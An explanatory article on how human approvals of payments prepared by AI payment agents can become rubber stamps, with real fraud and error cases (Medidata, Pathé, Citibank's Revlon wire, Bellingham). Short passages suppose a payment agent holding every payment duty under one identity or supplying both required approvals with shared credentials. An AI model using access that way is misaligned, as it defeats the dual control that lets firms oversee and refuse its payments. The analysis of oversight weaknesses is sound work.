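# Rubber-stamp approvals of payments initiated by AI agents

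## What is a payment approval, and what changes when an AI agent makes the request?

A payment approval is the consent that a person, the *approver*, must give before money leaves a firm's account. Firms require it for supplier invoices, payroll and transfers to guard against mistakes and theft. Software companies now sell *payment agents*, which are AI systems that can prepare or start payments on a firm's behalf. Most firms that use AI for this work still want a person to look at its output. How much protection this gives depends on how often that person would stop a payment that should not go out. An approver gives a *rubber-stamp approval* by consenting without the examination that could have led to a refusal. It looks the same as a careful approval in the firm's records.

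### One invoice, from receipt to release

Suppose a food company orders 4,000 cartons, and the packaging supplier emails an invoice for $18,400. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000) is still a useful guide to what should happen next. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, wrote it for federal agencies, but a private firm's accounts-payable department (the staff who handle supplier bills) follows broadly the same steps.

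A clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order and with the receiving report that the warehouse filled in on delivery. The clerk checks the description, quality and unit price of the goods, and the quantities ordered, received and billed. If the warehouse counted only 3,800 cartons, the clerk reduces the invoice to $17,480. Accountants call this a three-way match, and accounting software can enforce it. Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* describes a bookkeeper who lets the firm pay an invoice only after it agrees with the order lines and the product receipts. The clerk then codes the invoice, assigning the cost to a ledger account and a department, and prepares the payment by entering the payee, bank account, amount and date. The account number normally comes from the supplier's record in the firm's vendor list, so whoever last edited that record has in effect chosen where the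 money goes.

The first approver is usually the manager whose department ordered the cartons. This manager sees the invoice and its coding, and can check things that finance staff cannot easily check, such as whether the cartons arrived and met the specification. The manager probably cannot tell whether the supplier's bank details are correct.

The second approver works in finance. In a federal agency this is the certifying officer, who in some circumstances is personally liable for the payment. GAO expects the officer to establish that the law permits the payment, that funds are available for the purpose, that the goods arrived and match the order, that the earlier approvals exist, and that quantities, prices and sums are correct. The officer has not seen the goods and depends heavily on the file the staff put together.

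Release happens at the bank. Nacha (2019), which writes the rules for ACH payments between US bank accounts, recommended that banks urge their business customers to use "dual control," in which one employee creates the payment file and another approves and releases it on a different computer. This is a form of *dual authorization* (also called maker-checker or the four-eyes principle), which requires at least two people to act before a payment goes out.

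The person at this last step may see very little. South Shore Bank's *Payments Approval*, a guide for business customers, describes a list that shows the payment's name and amount, with details one click away. The approver chooses Approve or Decline. If they decline, the person who set up the payment gets an email. After an approval, the bank phones or texts the approver to confirm their identity, but this does not show whether anyone looked at the invoice.

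### The same invoice with a payment agent

An AI agent can take the clerk's place. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes one in the company's Business Central accounting software. The agent monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts their contents, identifies the supplier, proposes a ledger account for each line and produces a draft purchase invoice. A person must approve any new vendor record and any conversion of a draft into a purchase invoice, and the agent posts nothing to the accounts without approval.

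Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, automates more of the process. It can turn a draft into a bill when the policy checks pass and recent coding for that vendor has been accurate, though the bill still goes to the customer's approvers. For eligible invoices, it can also create a virtual card for the exact amount and enter the card details in the supplier's payment portal on the due date.

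Using an AI agent changes how the payee is chosen. A clerk who has dealt with the packaging supplier for years picks its record from memory. Microsoft's agent looks for an exact match on a registration number and for similar names and addresses. If exact matching fails, it runs an AI search over the vendor list and past transactions. Microsoft tested the agent against human reviewers on hundreds of invoice scenarios, and warns that its vendor matches can still be wrong and that it cannot understand business context as people do. A later approver sees a plausible supplier name whether or not the match is right.

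The invoice may also be fraudulent. In *business email compromise* (BEC), criminals use a forged or hijacked message to persuade staff to pay into their account. Nacha's *Payments Innovation Alliance Releases Business Email Compromise Response Action Plan* gives the typical example, an invoice that appears to come from a known vendor but has new payment details. The usual defence is *call-back verification*, which means confirming the instruction through contact details already on file, never those in the request. Clear Lake Bank's *ACH Origination Rules & Updates* suggests a check of this kind when a request to change a bank account arrives by email. A suspicious clerk can decide to phone the vendor, but when an agent handles the invoice, the call happens only if somebody has built it into the process.

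An agent can also change what the approver reads. Without an agent, a clerk compared the order, the delivery record and the invoice, which came from three different places. With one, the approver may mainly read the result of a comparison made by the same system that is requesting the payment. Microsoft's side panel shows the reasons for each vendor match and account suggestion, and Ramp shows the findings of its policy review at the top of the bill. These notes may well be better than a hurried clerk's, but if the agent has matched the wrong supplier, its explanation will probably support that match. People are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves.

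Accounting rules try to keep any one employee from handling every step of a payment. The University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual* forbids the same person to issue a purchase order, match the receiving evidence, match the invoice and authorize the payment. An AI agent with wide access could do all four. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, treats an AI system that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments as a bigger risk than one that invents figures, because it brings decades of financial controls under one identity. Microsoft's design partly addresses this risk by giving the agent its own user identity, logged actions and permissions that an administrator sets. How much that helps depends on how narrowly the administrator sets those permissions.

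Requests can also arrive much faster. Microsoft limits its agent to 100 emails a day and ten attachments per email, so the agent could in principle handle up to 1,000 attachments a day. A single approver who spent one minute on each would need more than sixteen hours. The law firm Freshfields points out in *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) that an agent can legitimately produce, within seconds, a burst of payment requests like those that banks associate with compromised accounts.

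Volume was a problem long before AI. GAO wrote in 2000 that the number of transactions, the spread of offices and the pressure to pay promptly made it "virtually impossible" for certifying officers to review every invoice. Even an approver who opens every request may develop *approval fatigue*, scrutinizing requests less as they handle more of them.

### Approving a payment, a batch or a rule

So far the approver has looked at one invoice at a time. The clearest example of one-at-a-time approval is in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical specification for shopping agents, not for accounts-payable departments. In its "Human Present" mode, the user sees one finished checkout and approves both it and the payment. A cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of the data, ties the approval to that checkout, so a later change to the contents would be detectable.

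A firm that pays 300 suppliers on a Friday may prefer to approve all the payments at once, which is called batch approval. The clerk or agent puts the payments into a file, and the approver releases it. Nacha's dual control works at this file level. The approver can compare the total with the expected figure and scan the list for odd names, but an altered account number on one of the 300 lines doesn't change the total.

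A *spending mandate* is advance permission for an agent to pay within stated limits without approval of each payment. In AP2's "Human Not Present" mode, the user approves a set of constraints. The agent later assembles a purchase and signs it with its own key, and conventional software on the merchant's and payment providers' side checks the purchase against the constraints. Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a guide to payment cards for AI agents, gives an example in which the agent can pay only airlines and hotels, up to $100 per charge and $1,000 a month.

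Under a mandate, a person exercises judgment when setting the rule, and software can refuse only what the rule excludes. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every preference the traveller stated but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags.

### Counting what an approver catches

Suppose an approver receives 1,000 payment requests, 5 of which are bad because of fraud or error. The *catch rate* is the share of bad requests the approver refuses. The *false rejection rate* is the share of good requests the approver refuses, and the *approval rate* is the share of all requests the approver approves. Four imaginary approvers would score as follows.

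| Approver | Bad requests refused (of 5) | Good requests refused (of 995) | Approval rate | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Makes no mistakes | 5 | 0 | 99.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses five wrong ones | 0 | 5 | 99.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Careful but fallible | 4 | 20 | 97.6% | 80% | 2.0% |

Suppose 5 of 1,000 payment requests are bad. An approver who accepts everything is right 99.5% of the time but stops none of the bad payments. A perfect approver accepts 99.5% of requests instead of 100%, and so does an approver who refuses five good payments and accepts all five bad ones. Any payment system can log an approval rate, but the rate is a poor measure of review quality unless the share of bad requests is known.

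Vendors' figures often don't show whether customers reviewed what they approved. Ramp reports that its agents issued 90,000 approval recommendations and that customers accepted 90% of them. That rate could equally result from customers checking each recommendation and finding most of them sound, or from many customers clicking through without looking.

Raising the catch rate also means delaying more legitimate payments. The careful approver in the table delays 20 of them to stop 4 bad ones, and has to stay alert through 199 good requests for every bad one. Research on visual search suggests that this is hard, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

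### What a meaningful approval requires

An approval is more than a rubber stamp only if the approver could have refused it for good reasons. To do that, the approver needs relevant evidence. For the cartons, this means the order, the warehouse's count and the bank account on file; a supplier's name and an amount are not enough. The approver also needs enough time to examine the evidence, which GAO's certifying officers no longer had by 2000.

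Competence matters too, and with automated systems it includes some understanding of how the system works. GAO's *Payment Processing*, a 2005 review of electronic billing in a federal programme, held that certifying officers remain responsible when payment systems are automated and must know enough about the systems they rely on.

The approver also needs to be independent of the requester, because an approver who gets every fact from the agent cannot notice when the agent is wrong. As a related safeguard, AP2 requires the screen where a user gives consent to run on conventional code, without a language model.

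Finally, the approver needs real power to refuse. A Decline button alone doesn't provide it, because a refusal may delay payroll or annoy a supplier, while a careless approval usually has no consequences. Having to explain every refusal to a superior also makes it harder for a junior employee to refuse.

### How far firms let agents pay in 2026

There seems to be no public count of the payments that agents release without a person's approval. The available evidence is mostly surveys of adoption and intention, and companies that sell finance software paid for several of them. PYMNTS (2025) found in July that 43% of firms already using or piloting agents would let them carry out tasks with human approval, and that none would allow full autonomy.

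AI has since become common in accounts payable, mainly under human supervision. PYMNTS's *CFOs Are Sitting on Hidden Cash but May Not Know It* reports that 72% of companies had adopted AI for accounts payable within two years, but only 22% used it at full scale. Most favoured human review, either of every AI decision or of the exceptions. *Finance leaders back AI spending in accounts payable* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers a survey of 231 decision-makers in four countries, commissioned by the software company Basware. In that survey, 67% said their teams used AI for particular accounts-payable tasks, and 39% said they were ready to scale it up.

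In narrower settings, agents make payments without a fresh approval. CTMfile, a news service for corporate treasurers, lists paying pre-approved invoices among the early uses of agents. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* describes corporate cards that agents can use to pay vendors and book travel, subject to spending limits, merchant restrictions and approval policies. For employee expenses such as lunches, which carry much less risk than supplier invoices, Ramp claims that its agents approve low-risk claims themselves and pass only 10–15% to people.

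People in the payments industry remain cautious in public. Nacha's *How AI is Integrated into Modernized Payment Models* (2026) reports that the consultant Jagdeep Sahota told a conference he would hold back from letting a model decide independently to move money, because one misdirected payment could put a company on the front page. Goodwin interprets recent Visa and Mastercard rules as an attempt to slow adoption. Finance departments, however, often face pressure to adopt AI quickly. Journal of Accountancy's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI* describes a survey by the tax-software company Avalara in which 70% of respondents said their focus was entirely or mostly on speed, and 7% said that governance of AI came first.

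## How have fraudulent payments got past human approvers?

Criminals steal billions of dollars a year through payments that the victims' own staff send. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts reported losses from business email compromise (BEC) at about $3.05 billion in 2025. Only investment fraud cost victims more. The average loss across the 24,768 BEC complaints was about $123,000, roughly six times the average for all crimes reported to the center. Nacha's *FBI's IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025) gives the FBI's 2024 figures as 21,442 BEC complaints and nearly $2.8 billion in losses.

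These totals do not show how many people approved each payment. One complaint may concern a wire that the owner of a small firm sent alone, and another a wire that went through a clerk, a manager and a finance director. CyberScoop points out that the totals are also incomplete, because the FBI counts only what victims submit and an unknown number never report. Evidence of what approvers did has to come from the few frauds that a regulator or a court has examined. The cases below are all real payments by firms, but people, rather than payment agents, prepared them.

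### Nine companies with approval rules on paper

The SEC, the US securities regulator, investigated nine public companies that had lost money to business email compromise (BEC). It published its findings on October 16, 2018, to warn other companies, and did not penalize the nine. Each company lost at least $1 million and two lost more than $30 million, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary, *SEC Issues Report on Cybersecurity Internal Controls* (2018). Together they lost nearly $100 million and never recovered most of it. The largest loss was more than $45 million, according to *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies* by Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues.

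The companies' rules should have made this fraud difficult. Payment requests needed sign-off at set levels, managers had to approve wires before they went out, and staff were supposed to confirm any change to a vendor's details.

In some of the frauds, a criminal posed as a senior executive, usually the chief executive, and emailed someone in finance. The criminal described an urgent, secret deal and told the employee to work with an outside lawyer, who then asked for large wires to foreign accounts. The criminals generally used the names of real lawyers and law firms but gave contact details that led to an accomplice. Some emails falsely implied that the government was overseeing the deal, and a few named the SEC. The recipients were typically mid-level staff who were not involved in such deals and rarely heard from the executive. Breheny, Lawrence and colleagues (2018) note in *SEC Investigative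 Report on Cybersecurity Emphasizes Internal Controls* that the fraud required little technical skill, only an email address that seemed to belong to an executive.

Other criminals broke into the email accounts of the companies' foreign suppliers. They wrote to the companies' procurement staff and learned which orders and invoices were outstanding. Then they asked for a change of bank details and attached doctored invoices showing the new account. Procurement staff passed the details to the accounting staff who maintained the vendor records, and the companies paid genuine debts into the criminals' accounts. One company paid eight invoices this way over several months. It found out when the real supplier complained about overdue bills.

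Some employees broke or misread the approval rules. At one company, the person who received the fake executive's email ignored the dual-authorization requirement for wires and directed unqualified subordinates to sign off on them. The subordinates were probably in no position to object. At another company, an employee misread the authorization policy and believed he could approve payments at a level reserved for the chief financial officer.

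The more common mistake was to treat the fraudulent emails as sufficient grounds for a large wire or a change to a vendor's bank details. The SEC found that in each case employees understood the existing controls to allow this. Staff at these companies could therefore follow the rules as they understood them and still send the money to a thief. A rule that an executive must authorize a payment does little good unless it also says how the approver should confirm that the executive has done so.

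The SEC also found many recipients who asked no questions, even when the request was clearly outside their job or when the requests kept coming. One company sent 14 wires at the request of a fake executive over several weeks, until a foreign bank uncovered the fraud.

The SEC attributed the frauds to employees who did not understand the controls well enough or did not recognize the warning signs. That is plausible for a mid-level employee who has never handled an acquisition. It is less convincing for two of the other victims, chief accounting officers who started payments in response to fake executive emails, because they presumably knew the payment rules. Most of the nine companies also had some training before the frauds, so a lack of instruction cannot be the whole explanation.

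### Medidata: the same approvers, two days apart

In a lawsuit between Medidata, which provides cloud software for clinical trials, and its insurer, the judge set out what each employee did. According to *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co* (U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, 2017), Medidata told its finance department in the summer of 2014 that it might make an acquisition and that staff should be ready to help with large transactions at short notice.

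On September 16, Alicia Evans, an accounts-payable employee who processed travel and entertainment expenses, received an email that seemed to come from Medidata's president. It said the company was close to finalizing an acquisition, that this was strictly confidential, and that a lawyer named Michael Meyer would contact her. Evans replied that she would make it a priority.

The email showed the president's name, address and photograph. An email carries two sender addresses, one on an electronic envelope and one on the letter inside. The thief's real address was on the envelope, but recipients saw only the address on the letter, which was the president's. Gmail, which Medidata used, automatically matched that address to the president's entry in a list of contacts and added the name and picture, which made the forged email look more genuine.

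A man calling himself Meyer phoned Evans the same day and demanded a wire transfer, saying there was no time for a paper check. Evans told him she needed an email from the president requesting the wire, and approval from Ho Chin, a vice president, and Josh Schwartz, the director of revenue. This was a reasonable answer, but in giving it she told the thief what Medidata's procedure required.

The thief then sent Evans, Chin and Schwartz a group email, again apparently from the president, asking them to process and approve a payment. The thief wrote that the president had already spoken with Evans, that she would file the wire, and that the other two should sign off. Evans logged on to Chase Bank's online system, entered the account details Meyer had given her and submitted the wire. Schwartz and Chin logged on and approved it, and $4,770,226 left Medidata's account.

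Meyer asked for another wire on September 18. This time the fraud failed.

| | September 16 | September 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Evans | Prepared the wire | Prepared the wire |
| Schwartz | Approved it | Approved it |
| Chin | Approved it | Found the "Reply To" address suspicious |
| Contact with the president | Emails from the impostor | A newly written email to the real president |
| Outcome | $4,770,226 sent | Staff discovered the fraud |

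Medidata had not changed its procedure between the two wires, and the same three people handled both. The second time, Chin noticed the reply address, became suspicious and told Evans. She then wrote a new email to the president instead of replying to the one she had. A reply would presumably have gone to the thief, who could have confirmed the request. The new email reached the president, who told them the request was false.

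The judge did not explain why Chin noticed the address the second time but not the first. Another large request after only two days may have struck him as odd. He may also have had more time or been lucky. Schwartz had the same role, and the request supposedly came from the same president, but Schwartz approved both wires.

Chin found the clue in the email, not in the payment waiting for his approval. The bank's system could have displayed the account number and amount accurately, and both would still have matched Meyer's instructions. An approver who saw only the payment would have had less reason to be suspicious than Chin did.

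Medidata's insurer refused to cover the loss, arguing among other things that employees had authorized the wire and that the company therefore knew of it and consented. The judge disagreed, writing that the thief had obtained the consent of several senior employees by trick and that "larceny by trick is still larceny." The Second Circuit upheld the decision in *Medidata v Federal Insurance* (2018), reasoning that the fraudsters had attacked the email system by making their messages appear to come from a high-ranking member of the company. National Law Review's *Second Circuit Finds Commercial Crime Coverage For $4.8M Email Spoofing Loss* describes the payment as a transfer to China that the fraudster had presented as part of an acquisition.

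Other victims have had less success with their insurers. The Medidata judge discussed an earlier case in which thieves used phone calls, forged emails and false documents to divert payments that a company called Apache owed to a vendor. The appeal court in that case, applying Texas law, denied coverage under a similar policy because it saw the email as only one step in a flawed process that ended with Apache authorizing the payments itself. An insurer can therefore dispute a claim by citing a human approval as evidence that the firm consented to the fraudulent payment.

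### Pathé: doubts in writing, and €19.2 million paid

Chin's doubt led to a question that the president could answer, but two executives at Pathé Nederland, a Dutch cinema company with a French parent, kept paying despite serious doubts. Von Sychowski (2018) recounts the case in *Details of Pathé Nederland’s €19.2M Loss to “CEO-fraud” Revealed*, based on a ruling by the District Court of Amsterdam.

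On March 8, 2018, someone posing as the chief executive of the French parent sent emails to the Dutch company's chief executive, Dertje Meijer. The impostor described a confidential acquisition in Dubai, told her to reply only to the French executive's "personal" address and asked for a payment of €826,521, which he said the parent would repay at the end of the month. Meijer was surprised that the request had come to the Dutch subsidiary and asked whether the payment could go ahead without the supervisory board. The impostor assured her that he would take care of it. She forwarded the email to her finance director, Edwin Slutter, with the comment "Strange, is it not?"

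Infosecurity Magazine's *Dutch Film Boss Sacked After €19m BEC Loss* reports that Meijer nevertheless authorized the first payment after consulting Slutter and receiving an invoice for the amount. A document with the names and signatures of the French chief executive and the family shareholders arrived the next day. The invoice and the document gave the executives more to examine, but both came from the people asking for the money.

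The fraudsters wanted the next payment, €2,479,563, on March 13. Meijer asked for a phone call. They replied by email that a call would be against the standards of KPMG, the accounting firm supposedly involved in the deal. She forwarded the exchange to Slutter, who replied, "Curious process. Never experienced anything like that." Two further payments brought the total to €19,244,304 by March 27. About €15.9 million of that was paid after both executives had put their doubts in writing.

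The size of the payments finally exposed the fraud. Pathé Nederland did not have enough money for the later ones, so it drew on the French parent's cash pool, a fund shared within the group. On March 28 the head office in Paris asked what the withdrawals were for, and the two sides quickly realized the payments were fraudulent.

Inexperience with money does not explain this case well. DutchNews.nl's *Internet con men ripped off Pathe NL for €19m in sophisticated fraud* (2018) says that Slutter had worked for years as an accountant at KPMG, the firm whose name the fraudsters used. Meijer had been in her job for less than a year, which may have made it harder for her to judge what was normal for the French parent company, but Slutter recognized that the process was abnormal and said so.

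Pathé suspended and then dismissed both executives, and Slutter went to court. The judges found no evidence that anyone at Pathé had taken part in the fraud or known of it, and concluded that a professional gang had won the executives' trust. The article *ceo fraude kostte pathe 19 miljoen euro*, in the Dutch trade publication Security Management, reports that the court thought it too strong to say Slutter had ignored warning signs. The court allowed his contract to end, but he received his salary until December 1.

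Meijer and Slutter looked at the request and noticed much of what was wrong with it, so it would be misleading to call these payments rubber-stamp approvals. They shared their doubts with each other and questioned the impostor, but they did not refuse the payments. There is no sign that either of them contacted the French head office by another route before it contacted them.

### Where the approvals failed

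The mistakes in these cases fall into four groups, though a single payment can involve several of them.

**Approvers checked the wrong thing** when criminals hijacked a real supplier's email account. This fraud can pass a three-way match because the company really did order and receive the goods. For example, the food company owes its packaging supplier $17,480 for cartons. A criminal could change only the bank account on the invoice and leave the quantity, price and total alone. The manager who confirms the delivery would be right about the cartons but would still be approving a theft. Matching the documents more carefully would not help, and a payment agent that did the matching would probably pass the invoice for the same reason. The approver would need to check that the bank account belongs to the supplier.

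**Trusting the preparer's check.** In the SEC's cases, accounting staff received the new bank details from colleagues in procurement. A message from a colleague looks much safer than an email from a stranger, so the staff may well have assumed that procurement had verified the change. The forged group email at Medidata encouraged a similar assumption. It told Chin and Schwartz that the president had already spoken to Evans, while Evans was relying on them to approve the wire. Each could treat the others' involvement as a safeguard, but all three had read the same forged email, so if it fooled one of them, it was likely to fool the others.

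An approver who relies on a payment agent's work is in a similar position, because the agent is the preparer. But these cases involve people trusting colleagues, so they don't show whether people trust software more or less.

**Deferring to apparent authority.** Approval systems are usually designed so that staff propose payments and someone more senior can refuse them. When a fraudster poses as an executive, the request seems to come from above the approver, so refusing looks like disobedience and may seem to put a large deal at risk. Secrecy also discourages the approver from talking to colleagues who would know whether the deal exists. At one of the SEC's nine companies, subordinates signed off wires under pressure from a real superior whom the fraudsters had deceived. Having software prepare the payment would not relieve this pressure if the approver still believed the chief executive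 wanted the money sent.

**Some approvers tried to verify the request through a channel the fraudster controlled.** This may be the most instructive failure, because the victims were trying to be careful. Evans asked for an email from the president, and the thief sent one. Meijer asked for a phone call, and the impostor refused by email. Staff at companies the SEC investigated dealt with a supposed lawyer using contact details the fraudsters had given them. A phone call is no protection either if the fraudster is on the line. Von Sychowski mentions a British healthcare-products company that lost £18.5 million after a man impersonating a senior colleague phoned a financial controller in its Scottish office. Several more calls and emails followed before the company sent the money.

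Medidata's remedy of writing a new email would not have worked everywhere either. The email reached the real president because the thief had only imitated the president's address. In the SEC's supplier cases, the criminals were inside the real email accounts, so a new email to the correct address could have reached them too. This risk is the reason for call-back verification with a phone number already on file.

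The Medidata fraud collapsed as soon as the president replied, and the Pathé fraud collapsed as soon as a question came from Paris. The reply and the question both came from people outside the fraudsters' control. The extra evidence that the fraudsters supplied, including the photograph, the invoice and the signed document, did not help the approvers and probably reassured them.

### The frauds that approvers stopped

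These cases are a heavily selected sample. A company that refuses a fraudulent payment has no loss to claim from its insurer and usually no reason to sue anyone. The SEC picked its nine companies because they were victims. Chin's discovery of the "Reply To" address at Medidata is probably public only because the first wire had succeeded two days earlier and led to a lawsuit.

Successful frauds can stay hidden as well. Von Sychowski observes that companies that fall for a fake executive prefer not to reveal the details. The known cases are therefore a small part of the frauds that approvers let through, and an even less reliable guide to the ones they stopped.

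For this reason, the FBI's totals cannot yield a catch rate. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 24,768 BEC complaints in 2025 represented one bad payment that an approver released. The approvers' catch rate would have been 80% if they had refused another 99,072 bad payments, but 10% if they had refused only 2,752. Reported losses would be the same in both cases. A rise in reported losses could likewise mean that approvers have become less careful, that criminals are making more attempts, or that more victims are reporting.

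Surveys of attempted fraud reveal little about how well approvers catch it. The SEC's report cites a study by Proofpoint, an email security company, which found that fraudulent emails had targeted nearly 89% of organizations at least once by the last quarter of 2017. But a targeted organization may have blocked the email automatically, or an employee may have deleted it, before any payment reached an approver. To measure approvers' performance, a survey would have to count the fraudulent requests that reached them and how many they refused.

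The SEC found that in many successful frauds, a foreign bank, a law enforcement agency or a supplier who had not received the money noticed the problem, rather than an approver or anyone else at the company. After the losses, the companies strengthened their payment authorization and their verification of vendor changes. They also improved account reconciliation and post-payment notices so that they could tell sooner when an approver had missed a fraud.

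## Why does a second approver add less protection than expected?

A second approver can add protection only by catching bad payments that the first one missed, and many of those would fool most people. At Medidata, for example, two people approved a fraudulent wire transfer after reading the same forged email.

### The arithmetic of two approvals

Suppose each of two approvers misses a share *m* of bad payments. If their misses are independent, each is equally likely to miss a bad payment whether or not the other does, and the share that both miss is *m*². With *m* = 0.2, one approver lets through 20 of every 100 bad payments, and two let through 4.

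Misses are rarely independent in practice. A skilful forgery is hard for both approvers to spot, and an obvious duplicate is easy for both. The correlation *r* measures this overlap. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both approvers always miss the same payments. The share that both miss is then:

m² + r·m(1 − m)

If each approver misses a fraction m of bad payments and their misses have correlation r, the probability that both miss the same bad payment is m² + r × m × (1 − m). The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12. The two approvers let through 12 of every 100 bad payments, three times as many as if their misses were independent.

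In that example, the first approver misses 20 bad payments and the second catches 8 of them, or 40%. The second approver would catch 80% of a random sample of bad payments. A firm that tested its approvers separately and multiplied their miss rates would therefore overestimate how many bad payments they catch together.

The second approver may also check less carefully because somebody has already checked the payment. If the approvers have different miss rates, m₁ and m₂, the share of bad payments that both miss is m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)). The table shows the effect when the second approver misses half of all bad payments instead of a fifth.

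| Situation | First approver misses | Second approver misses | r | Bad payments that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 20% | none present | n/a | 20% |
| Two careful approvers, independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| Two careful approvers, correlated | 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Second approver relaxes, independent | 20% | 50% | 0 | 10% |
| Second approver relaxes, correlated | 20% | 50% | 0.5 | 20% |
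| Both relax, independent | 50% | 50% | 0 | 25% |

When the second approver relaxes and the correlation between the two approvers' misses (r) is 0.5, the second approval adds nothing. If both relax because each is counting on the other, the firm does worse than with one careful approver. At r = 0.5, a rise in each approver's miss rate from 20% to about 31% is enough to make two approvers let through as many bad payments as one careful approver.

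These figures are only illustrations. There seems to be no published estimate of r for people who approve payments, whether a clerk or a payment agent prepared them.

### Citibank: three reviewers with the same wrong belief

In August 2020, Citibank sent out almost $900 million by mistake, even though three people had reviewed the payment. People had prepared it using ordinary banking software. The Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) sets out the facts, mostly following the trial judge's findings.

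Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On August 11, some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far. It did not intend to repay the loan itself, which was not due for another three years.

In Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, the easiest way to process the transaction, and perhaps the only one, was to enter it as though Revlon were paying off the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" so that the money would stay in the bank.

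Citibank required what it called "six-eye" approval. Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi, the "maker," entered the payment, and Arokia Raj, the "checker," reviewed it. Both worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor. Vincent Fratta, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, gave the final approval.

Flexcube sent money out of the bank by default. To stop it from sending the principal, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields. Ravi, Raj and Fratta all believed that the field for principal was enough, so Ravi filled in only that one. Raj and Fratta approved the entry, and Fratta noted in his approval that the principal was going to the wash account. Flexcube instead wired the principal to the lenders, using Citibank's own money.

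Fratta's remark shows he had thought about the thing that went wrong. Haste does not explain the error well, though the team had received Revlon's funds only at 4:54 that afternoon and may have felt some pressure to finish. With another hour, all three would probably have checked the screen against the same mistaken idea of how it worked. A fourth reviewer with the same belief would have approved the payment too. To catch the error, somebody needed to read the software's instructions or test what the settings did.

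Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Some recipients returned their money, but the managers acting for ten lenders kept about $500 million. They had a strong incentive to keep it because investors considered Revlon deeply insolvent and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value.

The trial judge ruled in February 2021 that the recipients could keep the money. The Second Circuit reversed the ruling on September 8, 2022, because the recipients had notice of the mistake and the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment. That December all ten recipients agreed to return the money and the judge dismissed the case, according to Bloomberg News' *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory*. Lawyers for both sides said in a filing that Citibank had by then received about three quarters of the mistaken payments,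 according to Reuters' *Citi ends litigation with Revlon lenders over $500 million accidental payment* (2022). Citibank at least knew who had its money and could sue them, which a victim of business email compromise usually cannot do.

### Bellingham: two approvals and one person

Citibank's three reviewers did look at the payment, but at the State Bank of Bellingham, a Minnesota bank with five employees, one person gave both required approvals. FindLaw reproduces the appeal court's decision in *State Bank of Bellingham v. BancInsure, Inc*.

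A bank sent wires through a Federal Reserve system that required two employees for each transfer. Each had to enter a user name, insert a physical token into the computer, and type a password and a passphrase. On October 27, 2011, employee Sharon Kirchberg completed a wire alone, using her own token and codes and then a colleague's. At the end of the day, she left both tokens in the computer and the computer running.

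Malware had already infected that computer. Overnight or early the next morning, a criminal used it to send two wires to banks in Poland. Kirchberg found them when she arrived at work. The Federal Reserve refused to reverse the transfers but warned the banks along the route, and one of those banks reversed one wire. Mondaq's *Eighth Circuit Affirms Coverage For Fraudulent Wire Transfer Despite Employee Negligence* reports that the two wires totaled $940,000. Kirchberg's bank lost $485,000.

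Kirchberg's wire on October 27 seems to have been legitimate, but sharing the credentials put both sets within reach of anyone who controlled the computer. For the criminal's wires, the system received valid credentials for two employees although no employee had approved anything. A small firm is especially exposed to this because, with only five employees, the second person will sometimes be out.

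The insurer refused to pay, saying that employees had violated the bank's security rules. The courts sided with the bank, which won $620,187.36, including interest. The appeal court accepted that the employees' negligence might have "played an essential role" in the loss, but held that the theft was not an inevitable result of their negligence and that the criminal's act was the overriding cause.

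A payment agent could give both approvals itself if it ran on a computer where both approvers were still logged in, or if someone gave it both sets of credentials for convenience. Two user names in the approval log would then be poor evidence that two people had consented.

### What happens when nurses check each other

Much of the research on double-checking comes from hospitals, where two nurses often verify a drug before one of them gives it to a patient. The comparison with payments is imperfect because a nurse can usually pick up the vial, while an approver has only a screen. But both jobs involve comparing instructions with records many times a day, and most of the instructions are correct.

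Researchers distinguish independent checks from primed ones. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* defines an independent check as one in which each nurse separately verifies the drug, the dose and the other essentials. In a primed check, one nurse shares information that may influence the other, for instance by announcing the dose and asking the colleague to confirm it.

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital while they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses:

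| Type of check where policy required two nurses | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses almost always followed the double-checking rule but almost never checked independently. For these doses, there was no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check (odds ratio 0.89), but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to show how well independent checking works.

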